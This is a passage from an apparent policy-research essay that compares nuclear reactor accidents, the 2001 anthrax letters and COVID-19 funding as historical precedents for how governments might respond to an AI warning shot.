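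A state can get this kind of leverage from a very small arsenal. Pierre Gallois, a French general, argued in 1960 that a weak country can deter a strong one by threatening more damage than its conquest would be worth. By that reasoning, 50 warheads may serve North Korea nearly as well as thousands serve Russia, if some would survive an attack. But Hiroshima only showed small states that the bomb existed and did not give them the means to make it. North Korea's first test came 61 years later, and its programme relied on Soviet training, a reactor at home and decades of priority over nearly everything else.

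No terrorist group has ever built a nuclear weapon. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo bought a sheep station in Australia in 1993 and looked for uranium there, but later used nerve gas instead. The main obstacle is still the one that Lilienthal's consultants identified in 1946. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Zaidi and Dafoe list lower barriers to entry as one way AI differs from nuclear technology, so the slow spread of the bomb to small actors may be a poor guide to how quickly AI could reach them.

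## Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power reactors had famous accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Because all three involved the same technology, they are easier to compare than most past disasters.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, water stopped flowing to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

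A near miss had already revealed the problem in September 1977, when a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators at first made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so it was not damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to alert its other customers, but it had not done so before the accident at Three Mile Island.

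Very little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island. *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that several studies had judged the effect on physical health negligible, though the accident had demoralised people nearby. About 140,000 of them left home after officials gave conflicting accounts of the danger. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, points out that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days before the accident.

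Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October that the main problem was people and organisations, including the attitudes of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The Kemeny commission couldn't agree on a moratorium on new plants, but it recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more control over management, a compromise that GAO endorsed.

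The NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980. It then required better training for operators, changes to control rooms, and emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. GAO had identified many of the same problems before the accident, so much of the diagnosis was ready when reform became politically possible. These measures were meant both to prevent accidents and to prepare for them, and they stayed in place after public alarm faded.

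### How far the accident reduced reactor orders

Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for ending American reactor construction. They ordered 41 in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than before, the cost of a reactor had more than doubled, and the average time to build one had risen from seven years in 1970 to twelve.

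Utilities had also begun cancelling reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. The Wilson Quarterly counted 40 cancellations in the four years before the accident and another 61 between then and the mid-1980s. Brookings (2016) puts the number after the accident at nearly 100, perhaps because it covers a longer period.

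The accident may still have caused some of those later cancellations. New safety rules made half-built plants more expensive, and public opinion had turned against nuclear power. Just before the accident, a poll found 53 percent in favour of more nuclear plants and 29 percent against, according to The Wilson Quarterly. Afterwards, opponents were in the majority for the first time. But a utility that cancelled a reactor in 1982 also faced high interest rates and weak demand, so nobody can say what share of the cancellations the accident caused. Koomey allows in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that the accident might have accelerated the existing trends somewhat.

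*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet, and that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths by displacing other fuels. The paper starts from an old goal of 1,000 American reactors by 2000. But utilities ordered only two reactors in 1978, the year before the accident, so the country had no realistic prospect of reaching that goal even without it. The figure may be a fair estimate of what the United States lost by not building reactors, but most of that loss can't be attributed to an overreaction to Three Mile Island.

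### Inspection by other companies

The industry also set up its own inspectors. Executives began planning in April and May 1979, months before Kemeny reported, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened that December. According to an NRC transcript, one of its founders later told the commissioners that the industry had equated safety with complying with regulations. Every company that runs an American nuclear plant has belonged to INPO since it opened.

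INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how an inspection works. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people, including engineers and reactor operators who work at other companies, visits each plant. They watch crews handle emergencies on a simulator, examine maintenance and training, and compare what they find with standards that often exceed the legal minimum. At the end, the chief executive hears the criticisms in person and learns the plant's rating, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). The company must say how it will correct each weakness, and the next team checks whether it has.

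Operators cooperated with INPO even though it cannot fine a company or revoke its licence. One motive was fear of each other's mistakes, because executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Joseph Rees called his book about the system *Hostages of Each Other*. One executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) said that companies knew they would "sink or swim together".

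Money was another motive. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, every reactor owner would have to contribute to the compensation if an accident caused large enough damages. The commentator Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and says it explains why the industry acted so fast. He probably overstates its effect, because the maximum contribution in 1979 was $5 million per reactor, while cleaning up Three Mile Island cost almost $1 billion. Ordinary insurance put steadier pressure on operators. The industry's mutual insurer reads INPO's reports and considers its ratings when setting premiums, and a company that INPO suspended would struggle to get any cover.

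INPO keeps its reports confidential, which makes it easier for a plant's staff to admit problems. But a chief executive can't easily ignore a bad report, because INPO's head can raise it with them and then with the company's board, and executives have to explain themselves to their peers at industry meetings. INPO's president told the US oil spill commission in 2010 that during its first fifteen years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). Some members resisted at first. After about five years, senior executives reviewed the arrangement and gave INPO more authority, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS.

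Peer pressure didn't always work quickly. INPO noticed trouble early at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose decline it traced back to an evaluation in December 1984. But it took a regulator with legal powers, the NRC, to close the plant. The NRC ordered the shutdown on 31 March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a long letter setting out years of poor performance, and the company's president resigned soon afterwards.

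The industry's overall record improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most had no automatic shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from its work rather than from the new NRC rules or the experience that operators gained over 25 years. But in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the near miss in 1977, found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

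Even so, INPO is an exception to the cycle of panic and neglect. It has lasted more than 45 years, partly because its members fund it and Congress doesn't have to renew its budget. Its success may now be weakening government oversight. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the NRC's chairman has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. Yet only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for suppliers.

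Other industries would find INPO hard to copy. The oil spill commission admired it, but noted that only 26 utilities owned America's reactors, at 66 sites (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). Most of those utilities were local monopolies when INPO began, so they lost little by showing their methods to one another. Even fewer companies build frontier AI, but they compete directly and guard their methods closely.

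### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine surged out of control during a badly run safety test. Explosions destroyed the building, and the reactor's graphite burned for days, releasing radioactive material that spread across Europe. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year and later moved about 200,000 more.

About 30 people died within three months of the Chernobyl accident. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated about 9,000 later cancer deaths, a figure that AI Impacts notes is disputed. The WHO's cancer research agency estimated about 16,000 across Europe by 2065, and the campaign group Greenpeace about 93,000. Nobody can count these deaths directly, because doctors can't distinguish cancers caused by the radiation from the many millions with other causes. Researchers instead multiply a tiny assumed risk by a very large population,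 so their estimates depend heavily on how many countries they include and whether they assume the smallest doses do any harm.

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident for two days. On 28 April workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected abnormal radiation, and after questions from Sweden, Moscow admitted there had been an accident. It gave a full technical account only in late August, at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

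By then, experts from more than 60 countries had drafted two treaties there in under four weeks. Governments adopted both on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion.

- The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when radioactive material may cross a border and endanger people in another country. The government responsible must at once tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and exactly where. It must then supply the information they need to protect themselves.
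- The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets rules for asking for and receiving help, including who directs it and who pays. A country that receives a request must answer promptly, but it doesn't have to send anything.

The Option Space gives much of the credit for this speed to the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its rivals. The agency also employed both nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers, which few international bodies did. It had published voluntary guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, which gave the drafters a starting point. By comparison, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 took 14 months even with a fast-track procedure.

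Politics also helped. On 14 May 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international system for prompt warning of accidents. His government had just been embarrassed by its silence about Chernobyl, and it could promise to report future accidents with little difficulty. We can't tell how the IAEA would have done if the Soviet Union had been reluctant or the treaty had required more.

Neither convention sets safety requirements for building or running reactors. They cover preparedness and emergency response but not prevention. Countries with large nuclear industries regarded reactor safety as a domestic matter, and the IAEA's safety standards remained voluntary. The conventions also didn't require the Soviet Union to compensate farmers abroad for contaminated crops and livestock, and it never did.

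A treaty on preventing accidents took another eight years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried about the Soviet-designed reactors still running in Eastern Europe, and in June 1994 a conference in Vienna adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It requires each country to have a regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. A country that can't make an old plant safe enough should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, though it may consider its energy needs when setting the date. Every three years, governments submit reports and question each other about them. The convention has no detailed technical standards and no penalties.

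Plant operators had moved faster. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow to exchange information and inspect each other's plants across borders. They modeled it on INPO, which American operators had set up ten years earlier, after Three Mile Island, to do the same within the United States.

Countries reacted very differently. Italy closed all its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987, while France kept building. The Soviet Union modified its other Chernobyl-type reactors but did not shut them down. Ukraine kept Chernobyl's last reactor running until December 2000.

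### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was designed to withstand less than 6 metres. The water knocked out the backup generators. Without cooling, three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people along the coast, hardly any of them at the plant.

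Radiation from Fukushima has killed few people, if any. The Japanese government has accepted that one worker's death from lung cancer was related to the radiation. AI Impacts cites a model that predicts about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, probably too few to detect. The evacuation did more harm. More than 150,000 people left their homes, including hospital patients and frail elderly people. Fukushima prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the evacuation and the hardship that followed.

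Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. In July 2012 a parliamentary inquiry called the accident a man-made disaster and blamed collusion between the regulators and the industry. A more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority started work that September, and its stricter standards took effect the following July. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident and ran none of them for almost two years from September 2013. By the end of 2025 it had restarted 14. The regulator has stayed strict, and in 2024 it rejected an application to restart a reactor that might stand above an active fault.

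Germany went further, although it had no comparable earthquake or tsunami risk. On 14 March 2011 Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended a recent extension of reactor lifetimes, and the next day the government announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months. Two weeks later the Greens won enough votes to lead a German state for the first time. On 30 June parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three closed on 15 April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

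Fukushima "spurred" this exit, as Camacho writes, but a centre-left government had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, after decades of protest that Chernobyl had intensified. Merkel's government had postponed the closures only a few months before Fukushima. The accident therefore revived a policy that was familiar and partly worked out, much as the *Exxon Valdez* spill revived stalled oil legislation. The earlier law also helps explain why Germany acted within months while Britain, which had no such law, still planned to build new reactors.

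Much less happened internationally. In September 2011 the IAEA's members adopted a non-binding, twelve-point Action Plan. Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, had suggested sending experts to randomly chosen plants, but the plan encouraged governments to invite them. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 convention to require reactor designs to prevent long-term contamination outside the plant. The United States and others objected, and in February 2015 governments settled for a declaration with no legal force.

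### What replaced the reactors

A strong response can also do harm. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha examined Germany's exit from nuclear power in a 2019 working paper. They used data on individual power plants to model how much electricity each would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost output, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. They also found that even the highest estimates of savings from avoided accidents and nuclear waste were far smaller than the costs.

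Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato made a larger estimate in the same year. They calculated that Germany and Japan could have prevented about 28,000 premature deaths by cutting coal instead of nuclear power between 2011 and 2017.

The gap between these results shows how much they depend on the alternative history each assumes. Jarvis and his colleagues assumed the reactors kept running and the rest of the power system adjusted, while Kharecha and Sato assumed a deliberate choice to reduce coal. Supporters of the exit object to both, arguing that the exit helped build public support for wind and solar power, so a Germany that had kept its reactors might have built less of either. The estimates could still be right even though coal burning in Germany fell over the decade, since it might have fallen faster with the reactors open.

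Fukushima also can't be blamed for the whole German phase-out, because the 2002 law would have closed most of the country's reactors by the early 2020s anyway. The accident is responsible only for the difference between that schedule and the later one that Merkel had just introduced. The death estimates also multiply small risks by large populations, as the Chernobyl estimates do. The evidence that polluted air kills is more direct, but anyone who rejects the Chernobyl figures because of this method should be equally wary of these.

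The exact toll is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that the closures increased deaths. Germany closed working reactors while it was still burning a lot of coal, and closing the coal plants first would almost certainly have saved lives. Japan's shutdown is easier to defend, because its regulator had just failed and its coast is exposed to tsunamis. Even so, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi linked the resulting rise in electricity prices to at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014, as people heated their homes less in winter.

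### Why only Chernobyl produced treaties

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm abroad | None | Contaminated land and food across Europe | Traces of radiation, no measurable harm |
| Source of the harm | Clear | Clear, once Moscow admitted it | Clear |
| IAEA in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International result | Voluntary safety reviews | Two binding conventions in five months | Non-binding plan |

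The Option Space lists harm across borders, clear attribution and existing institutions among the conditions that help a warning shot lead to an international agreement. Of these three, only harm to other countries was present at Chernobyl and absent at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. The source was clear in all three accidents and the IAEA existed throughout, so neither condition can explain why the results differed. Both may still be necessary, and Chernobyl suggests that they make agreement faster.

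Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and Chernobyl was unusual in other ways. It released far more radiation than Fukushima, and the Soviet silence exposed a specific gap in international law that a short treaty could fill. By 2011 governments had already filled that gap, and the remaining step was to adopt binding safety standards. These would have let other countries interfere with a government's reactors, and governments had refused them even after Chernobyl.

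## The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, soon after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted anthrax spores in letters from New Jersey to news organisations and two US senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Five people died: a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital worker in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Seventeen others fell ill. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that almost never spreads between people, so the letters could not have started an epidemic.

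The attack caused far more disruption than its death toll would suggest. A Senate office building closed for three months and Washington's main mail-sorting centre for more than two years. Health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days. Notes in the envelopes praised Allah, which led many people to suspect al-Qaeda or Iraq. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, reminded the UN Security Council of the letters while making the American case against Iraq.

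The government already had a biodefence programme to expand. *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (Clarke, 1999) explains that President Clinton launched it in 1998, partly because Iraq seemed to be hiding biological weapons and partly because the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, acknowledged that many people thought the programme exaggerated the threat, but after the letters few in Congress were willing to say so.

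On 10 January 2002 President Bush signed a $2.9 billion appropriation for bioterrorism. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that $1.1 billion of this was for local preparedness, disease surveillance and hospitals' capacity for a surge of patients. The government also ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American, although the letters had nothing to do with smallpox. It then asked up to 500,000 health workers to get vaccinated, and fewer than 40,000 agreed.

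### How much the United States spent

Fiscal 2001 is a fair baseline for American civilian biodefence spending because it ended on 30 September, five days before the first victim died. Researchers at a biosecurity centre now at Johns Hopkins University have added up the civilian biodefence budgets in a series of journal articles. An early article put the total at $414 million for fiscal 2001 and about $7.6 billion for fiscal 2005, an eighteenfold rise.

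*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) continued the series but combined the first five years into a single total of $24.4 billion. For those years, the table below uses figures from *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group. These figures are higher because they include more military spending. Amounts are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

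| Fiscal year | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | Sell and Watson | Part set aside for Project BioShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | | |
| 2002 | 5.0 | | |
| 2003 | 5.6 | | |
| 2004 | 7.2 | | 0.9 |
| 2005 | 9.5 | | 2.5 |
| 2006 | 6.7 | 5.8 | |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 5.5 | |
| 2008 | 6.8 (requested) | 5.5 | |
| 2009 | | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| 2010 | | 5.7 | |
| 2011 | | 5.7 | |
| 2012 | | 5.6 | |
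| 2013 | | 5.9 (estimated) | |
| 2014 | | 6.7 (requested) | 0.3 |

The peaks in 2005 and 2009 come mainly from Project BioShield, a fund for buying medicines and vaccines. Other one-off items include about $1.3 billion for the Postal Service and $20 million for cleaning Capitol Hill. Without BioShield, Sell and Watson's total stays between $5.5 billion and $6 billion from 2006 to 2013. Prices rose by about 16 percent over those years, so the money bought less, but the budget never fell back close to its level before the letters. In this respect the case doesn't fit the pattern of panic and neglect.

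Both parties supported the programmes, and Watson and Watson (2017) note in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* that Presidents Bush and Obama both made them a priority. It probably helped that most of the programmes also served purposes other than biodefence, such as basic research on infectious diseases or preparing hospitals for any disaster. These programmes accounted for $64.9 billion of the $78.8 billion that Sell and Watson counted from 2001 to 2014. The headline figures are harder to interpret as a result, because some of that work would have deserved funding without any threat of bioterrorism. Spending on programmes solely for biodefence was only about $520 million in 2013.

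The less conspicuous parts of the budget were neglected. Federal money for state and local preparedness was due to be 30 percent lower in 2014 than in 2002. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes only a brief surge in spending on state and local laboratories. Grants to prepare hospitals had fallen to $240 million by fiscal 2026, and the administration proposed abolishing them, according to the *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency.

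No single series covers the years since 2014, because the researchers switched to a wider count of "health security", which includes defences against chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* reported a fall of roughly $1 billion in this wider total since 2010. The center's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) listed funding of $14.2 billion for fiscal 2018 and a request of $13.6 billion for 2019.

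The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) counted $12.1 billion for biodefence in fiscal 2022, excluding emergency COVID-19 money. The most recent figure, from ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), is $6.7 billion for fiscal 2025, but it covers only medicines, vaccines and related work at four health agencies. Because the totals measure different things, they can't show whether biodefence spending has risen or fallen since 2014, but they do show that it is still large a quarter of a century after the letters.

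Very little of the money went to prevention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that efforts to stop states and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons received less than 2 percent of the total from 2001 to 2007. The Center wanted more spent on prevention, but the Office of Management and Budget's figures for 2023 are similar. Its table lists $264 million for prevention, about 2 percent of the request, and $5.9 billion for preparedness. (Its summary says 6 percent for prevention, which doesn't match the table, and it left $2.9 billion uncategorised.)

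Funding for prevention did grow for a while. A later edition of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's survey found that it had more than doubled since 2007. One Defense Department programme, which includes research partnerships and laboratory security abroad, received about $240 million in 2013.

### Project BioShield's guaranteed purchases

Hardly anyone buys an anthrax vaccine in an ordinary year, so a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars developing one has no market unless the government promises to buy it. Project BioShield, which Congress authorised in 2004, allowed the government to make that promise by signing a contract for a fixed number of doses while a product was still years from approval, with most of the payment due on delivery. Congress set aside $5.6 billion in advance for ten years of purchases, so companies didn't have to rely on future Congresses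 for the money.

The first large contract failed. In November 2004 the government agreed to pay VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen couldn't start a required clinical trial on time, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. Paying on delivery protected taxpayers, but it didn't help a small company fund the trials it had to complete first. Also in December 2006, Congress created an agency called BARDA to fund this late stage of development.

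Later contracts did better. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that BioShield had added 11 new products to the national stockpile, though its success was still much debated. The advance fund ran out in 2013, and Congress has since set the amount each year, so companies have less of a guarantee than they did in 2004. Congress provided $825 million in fiscal 2025 and $850 million in 2026, and the administration has requested $725 million for 2027.

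These purchases also create a lasting cost because medicines expire. Once regulators approve a product, the stockpile usually has to pay for replacements from its own budget. That budget was $980 million in fiscal 2025, and ASPR says it has not kept pace. ASPR estimates that anthrax alone will require $1.4 billion between 2025 and 2029. It made this estimate without considering competing priorities and would spend much of the money itself, so the figure is best treated as an upper estimate.

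The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade, nearly half of the stockpile's budget had gone to anthrax vaccines from Emergent BioSolutions. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile was short of masks. Other wealthy countries also invested in biodefence after the letters, but according to *Anthrax revisited* their budgets were orders of magnitude smaller.

### The FBI's conclusion

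The FBI at first pursued the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the army's biodefence institute in Maryland. In 2008 the government settled with him for $5.8 million. By then investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, who had spent decades on anthrax vaccines at the same institute. Ivins killed himself that July as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and concluded that he had sent the letters alone.

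The anthrax in the letters contained several rare genetic variants, and investigators looked for the same combination in more than 1,000 laboratory samples. They traced every match back to one flask that Ivins kept. They also cited as evidence his unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night before each mailing, and his false or misleading statements.

In 2011 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found the genetic link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The results were consistent with the flask as the source, but the same variants might have arisen separately in another culture. The collection of comparison samples also had gaps. The panel concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, and it did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. In 2014 Congress's auditor, GAO, also criticised the FBI's statistical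 methods. Senator Leahy, one of the intended victims, doubted that Ivins had acted alone.

The FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone. Ivins died before a trial, so no jury weighed the rest of the evidence. The panel did confirm that the letters contained a strain known from laboratory research, which makes someone with laboratory access a much more likely culprit than a terrorist cell starting from scratch.

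Prosecutors also suggested a motive. The army's anthrax vaccine programme was in trouble in 2001, and Ivins feared for his life's work until the letters rescued the programme. He was also a named inventor on patents for the type of vaccine that VaxGen later contracted to supply. If the prosecutors were right, Ivins created a warning shot to attract money to his own field, and the government responded much as he had hoped.

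The biodefence budget was almost seven years old when the FBI named Ivins. It had been created out of fear of foreign terrorists, and the news that the killer was probably an American government scientist changed the budget little.

### Tighter rules and wider access

Before the letters, an American laboratory had to register with the government if it sent or received certain dangerous pathogens, but not if it only kept them. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred some people, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction, from possessing them. A law of June 2002 required every laboratory holding a listed pathogen to register, keep an inventory, secure its stocks and accept inspections. Everyone with access had to pass an FBI background check.

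These rules were preventive, but they might not have stopped Ivins, a trusted employee with no criminal record. The government addressed the risk from insiders more directly in 2010, when President Obama ordered stricter controls for the most dangerous pathogens. Employers must now assess whether staff who work with these pathogens are reliable, before and after granting them access.

While the government tightened the rules, it also paid for more people to work with these pathogens. NIAID, the federal institute for infectious disease research, helped fund two large high-security laboratories and about a dozen smaller ones. GAO reported that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest level of containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. By 2008, about 15,000 people had permission to handle listed pathogens.

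Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, became the best-known critic of this expansion. He and others argued that if the attacker was an insider, the United States had responded by training more insiders. Background checks don't necessarily make up for this. If they halved the chance that any one person would misuse a pathogen, but the number of people with access tripled, the total risk would still rise by half.

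Defenders of the programme replied that nobody had vetted these workers before 2001, and that the research produced treatments for natural diseases as well as for those spread by weapons. Registration also made it possible to know who had the pathogens. Neither side can compare access before and after the letters, because the government kept no complete list of people with access before them. The number of registered organisations has since fallen from about 400 to fewer than 250. Even so, the boom in funding probably widened access during the 2000s, because NIAID grants for work on priority bioweapons agents rose from 33 in 1996–2000 to 497 in roughly the next four years.

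This count comes from a 2005 open letter that Ebright initiated and more than 750 researchers signed. They complained mainly that biodefence had drawn money and scientists away from more useful microbiology. NIAID denied this in *Science Open Letter* (2005), pointing out that its funding outside biodefence had grown by more than 50 percent since 2000. Both sides could be correct, because NIAID was counting its whole budget outside biodefence, while the critics were counting grants in particular fields, where the number had fallen by 27 to 41 percent.

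A related argument concerns knowledge rather than access to laboratories. Esvelt's December 2021 testimony to Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, warned about research that tries to identify which animal viruses could cause a pandemic. He argued that rogue states and terrorists generally cannot find such a virus themselves, but that thousands of trained people could use the findings once scientists published them. The researchers hope to prevent natural outbreaks, but Esvelt doubts this benefit and thinks it could not justify the risk even if everything went well. His estimate of thousands rests on rough assumptions about how many biologists have the necessary skills, and having the skills is very different from wanting to kill millions of people. The dispute over such experiments grew much sharper after COVID-19.

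### Whether alarm attracts small actors

Officials might also draw attention to a weapon by warning about it. The best evidence is a memo that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague in April 1999. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter found it on a computer in Kabul after the Taliban fled. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

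American officials had been expressing such worries. In 1997 William Cohen, the Secretary of Defense, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how small an amount of anthrax could threaten a city, and Clinton launched his biodefence programme the next year. Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, argued in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that such warnings had helped provoke the interest they described.

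The memo is only one document, and Zawahiri was trying to persuade a colleague to back a new project. Al-Qaeda may also have taken an interest in such weapons earlier than he remembered. But if he was telling the truth, he was responding to the claim that the weapons were easy to make. Officials could have told the public that an attack would be terrible without adding that almost anyone could carry one out.

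Al-Qaeda was interested in biological weapons, but investigators found no sign that it had produced a usable one. The group started with a budget of a few thousand dollars, recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and later set up a small laboratory in Afghanistan. The American invasion ended this work in late 2001.

Aum Shinrikyo had much greater resources and also failed. The sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets often estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, and recruits with scientific training. It began trying to make biological weapons in 1990, well before the American warnings of the late 1990s, so a small actor can become interested in such weapons without those warnings. In 1993 it released anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Its other biological attempts also killed no one. The sect then turned to nerve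 gas, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and injured thousands.

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of why the sect's biological weapons programme failed, Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members. The sect chose staff for their loyalty, and they lacked practical experience that books could not provide. Danzig and his colleagues were not entirely reassured, because Aum kept trying despite repeated failures, and another group with better luck or better scientists might succeed. Aum was rich and had years to work, but it killed nobody with biological weapons. The anthrax letters killed five people, and if the FBI was right, they were the work of one person using material and skills from a government laboratory.

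COVID-19 showed every small actor the harm a pathogen can do more vividly than any official warning could, and some extremists noticed. In March 2020 the FBI warned police that white supremacists were urging infected followers to spread the virus to police officers and Jews. Islamic State's newsletter described the pandemic as a divine punishment but advised its fighters to stay away from Europe. Gary Ackerman and Hayley Peterson, who study terrorism, wrote that year that the pandemic might renew some groups' interest in biological weapons.

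The public record since then contains more talk of biological attacks than evidence of the ability to carry them out. Several known cases involve ricin, a plant poison that cannot spread from person to person. The teenager who murdered three girls in Southport, England, in 2024 had also made ricin, though police did not classify his attack as terrorism. None of this shows that COVID-19 increased terrorists' interest in pathogens, since similar cases occurred before 2020. Public records also cannot rule out a secret programme. The Japanese police, for example, did not learn what Aum had released from its Tokyo building in 1993 until after the subway attack two years later.

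## COVID-19 and the money for pandemic preparedness

COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019 and reached almost every country within months. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) links it to more than 20 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023 and losses of more than $10 trillion, according to Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness*. Kidd asked what any change in pandemic risk since then suggests about funding after an AI warning shot. The answer depends heavily on which funding he meant, because governments spent vast sums responding to COVID-19 and comparatively little preparing for the next pandemic.

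### Trillions for the emergency

Congress passed six relief laws between March 2020 and March 2021 that provided about $4.6 trillion, by GAO's count. Most of this went to households, businesses and state governments that had lost income, and only a small part paid for fighting the virus. The International Monetary Fund put government support worldwide at almost $17 trillion by September 2021, including loans and guarantees.

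Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, was cheap by comparison. It began in May 2020 and had a budget of roughly $18 billion by the end of the year. Drug companies usually wait for trial results before they build factories, because most vaccines fail. Warp Speed paid for several candidates at once, helped fund factories while trials were still running, and ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December. BARDA, the agency that funds late-stage drug development, handled many of the contracts, so the biodefence money that followed the anthrax letters also helped against a natural disease.

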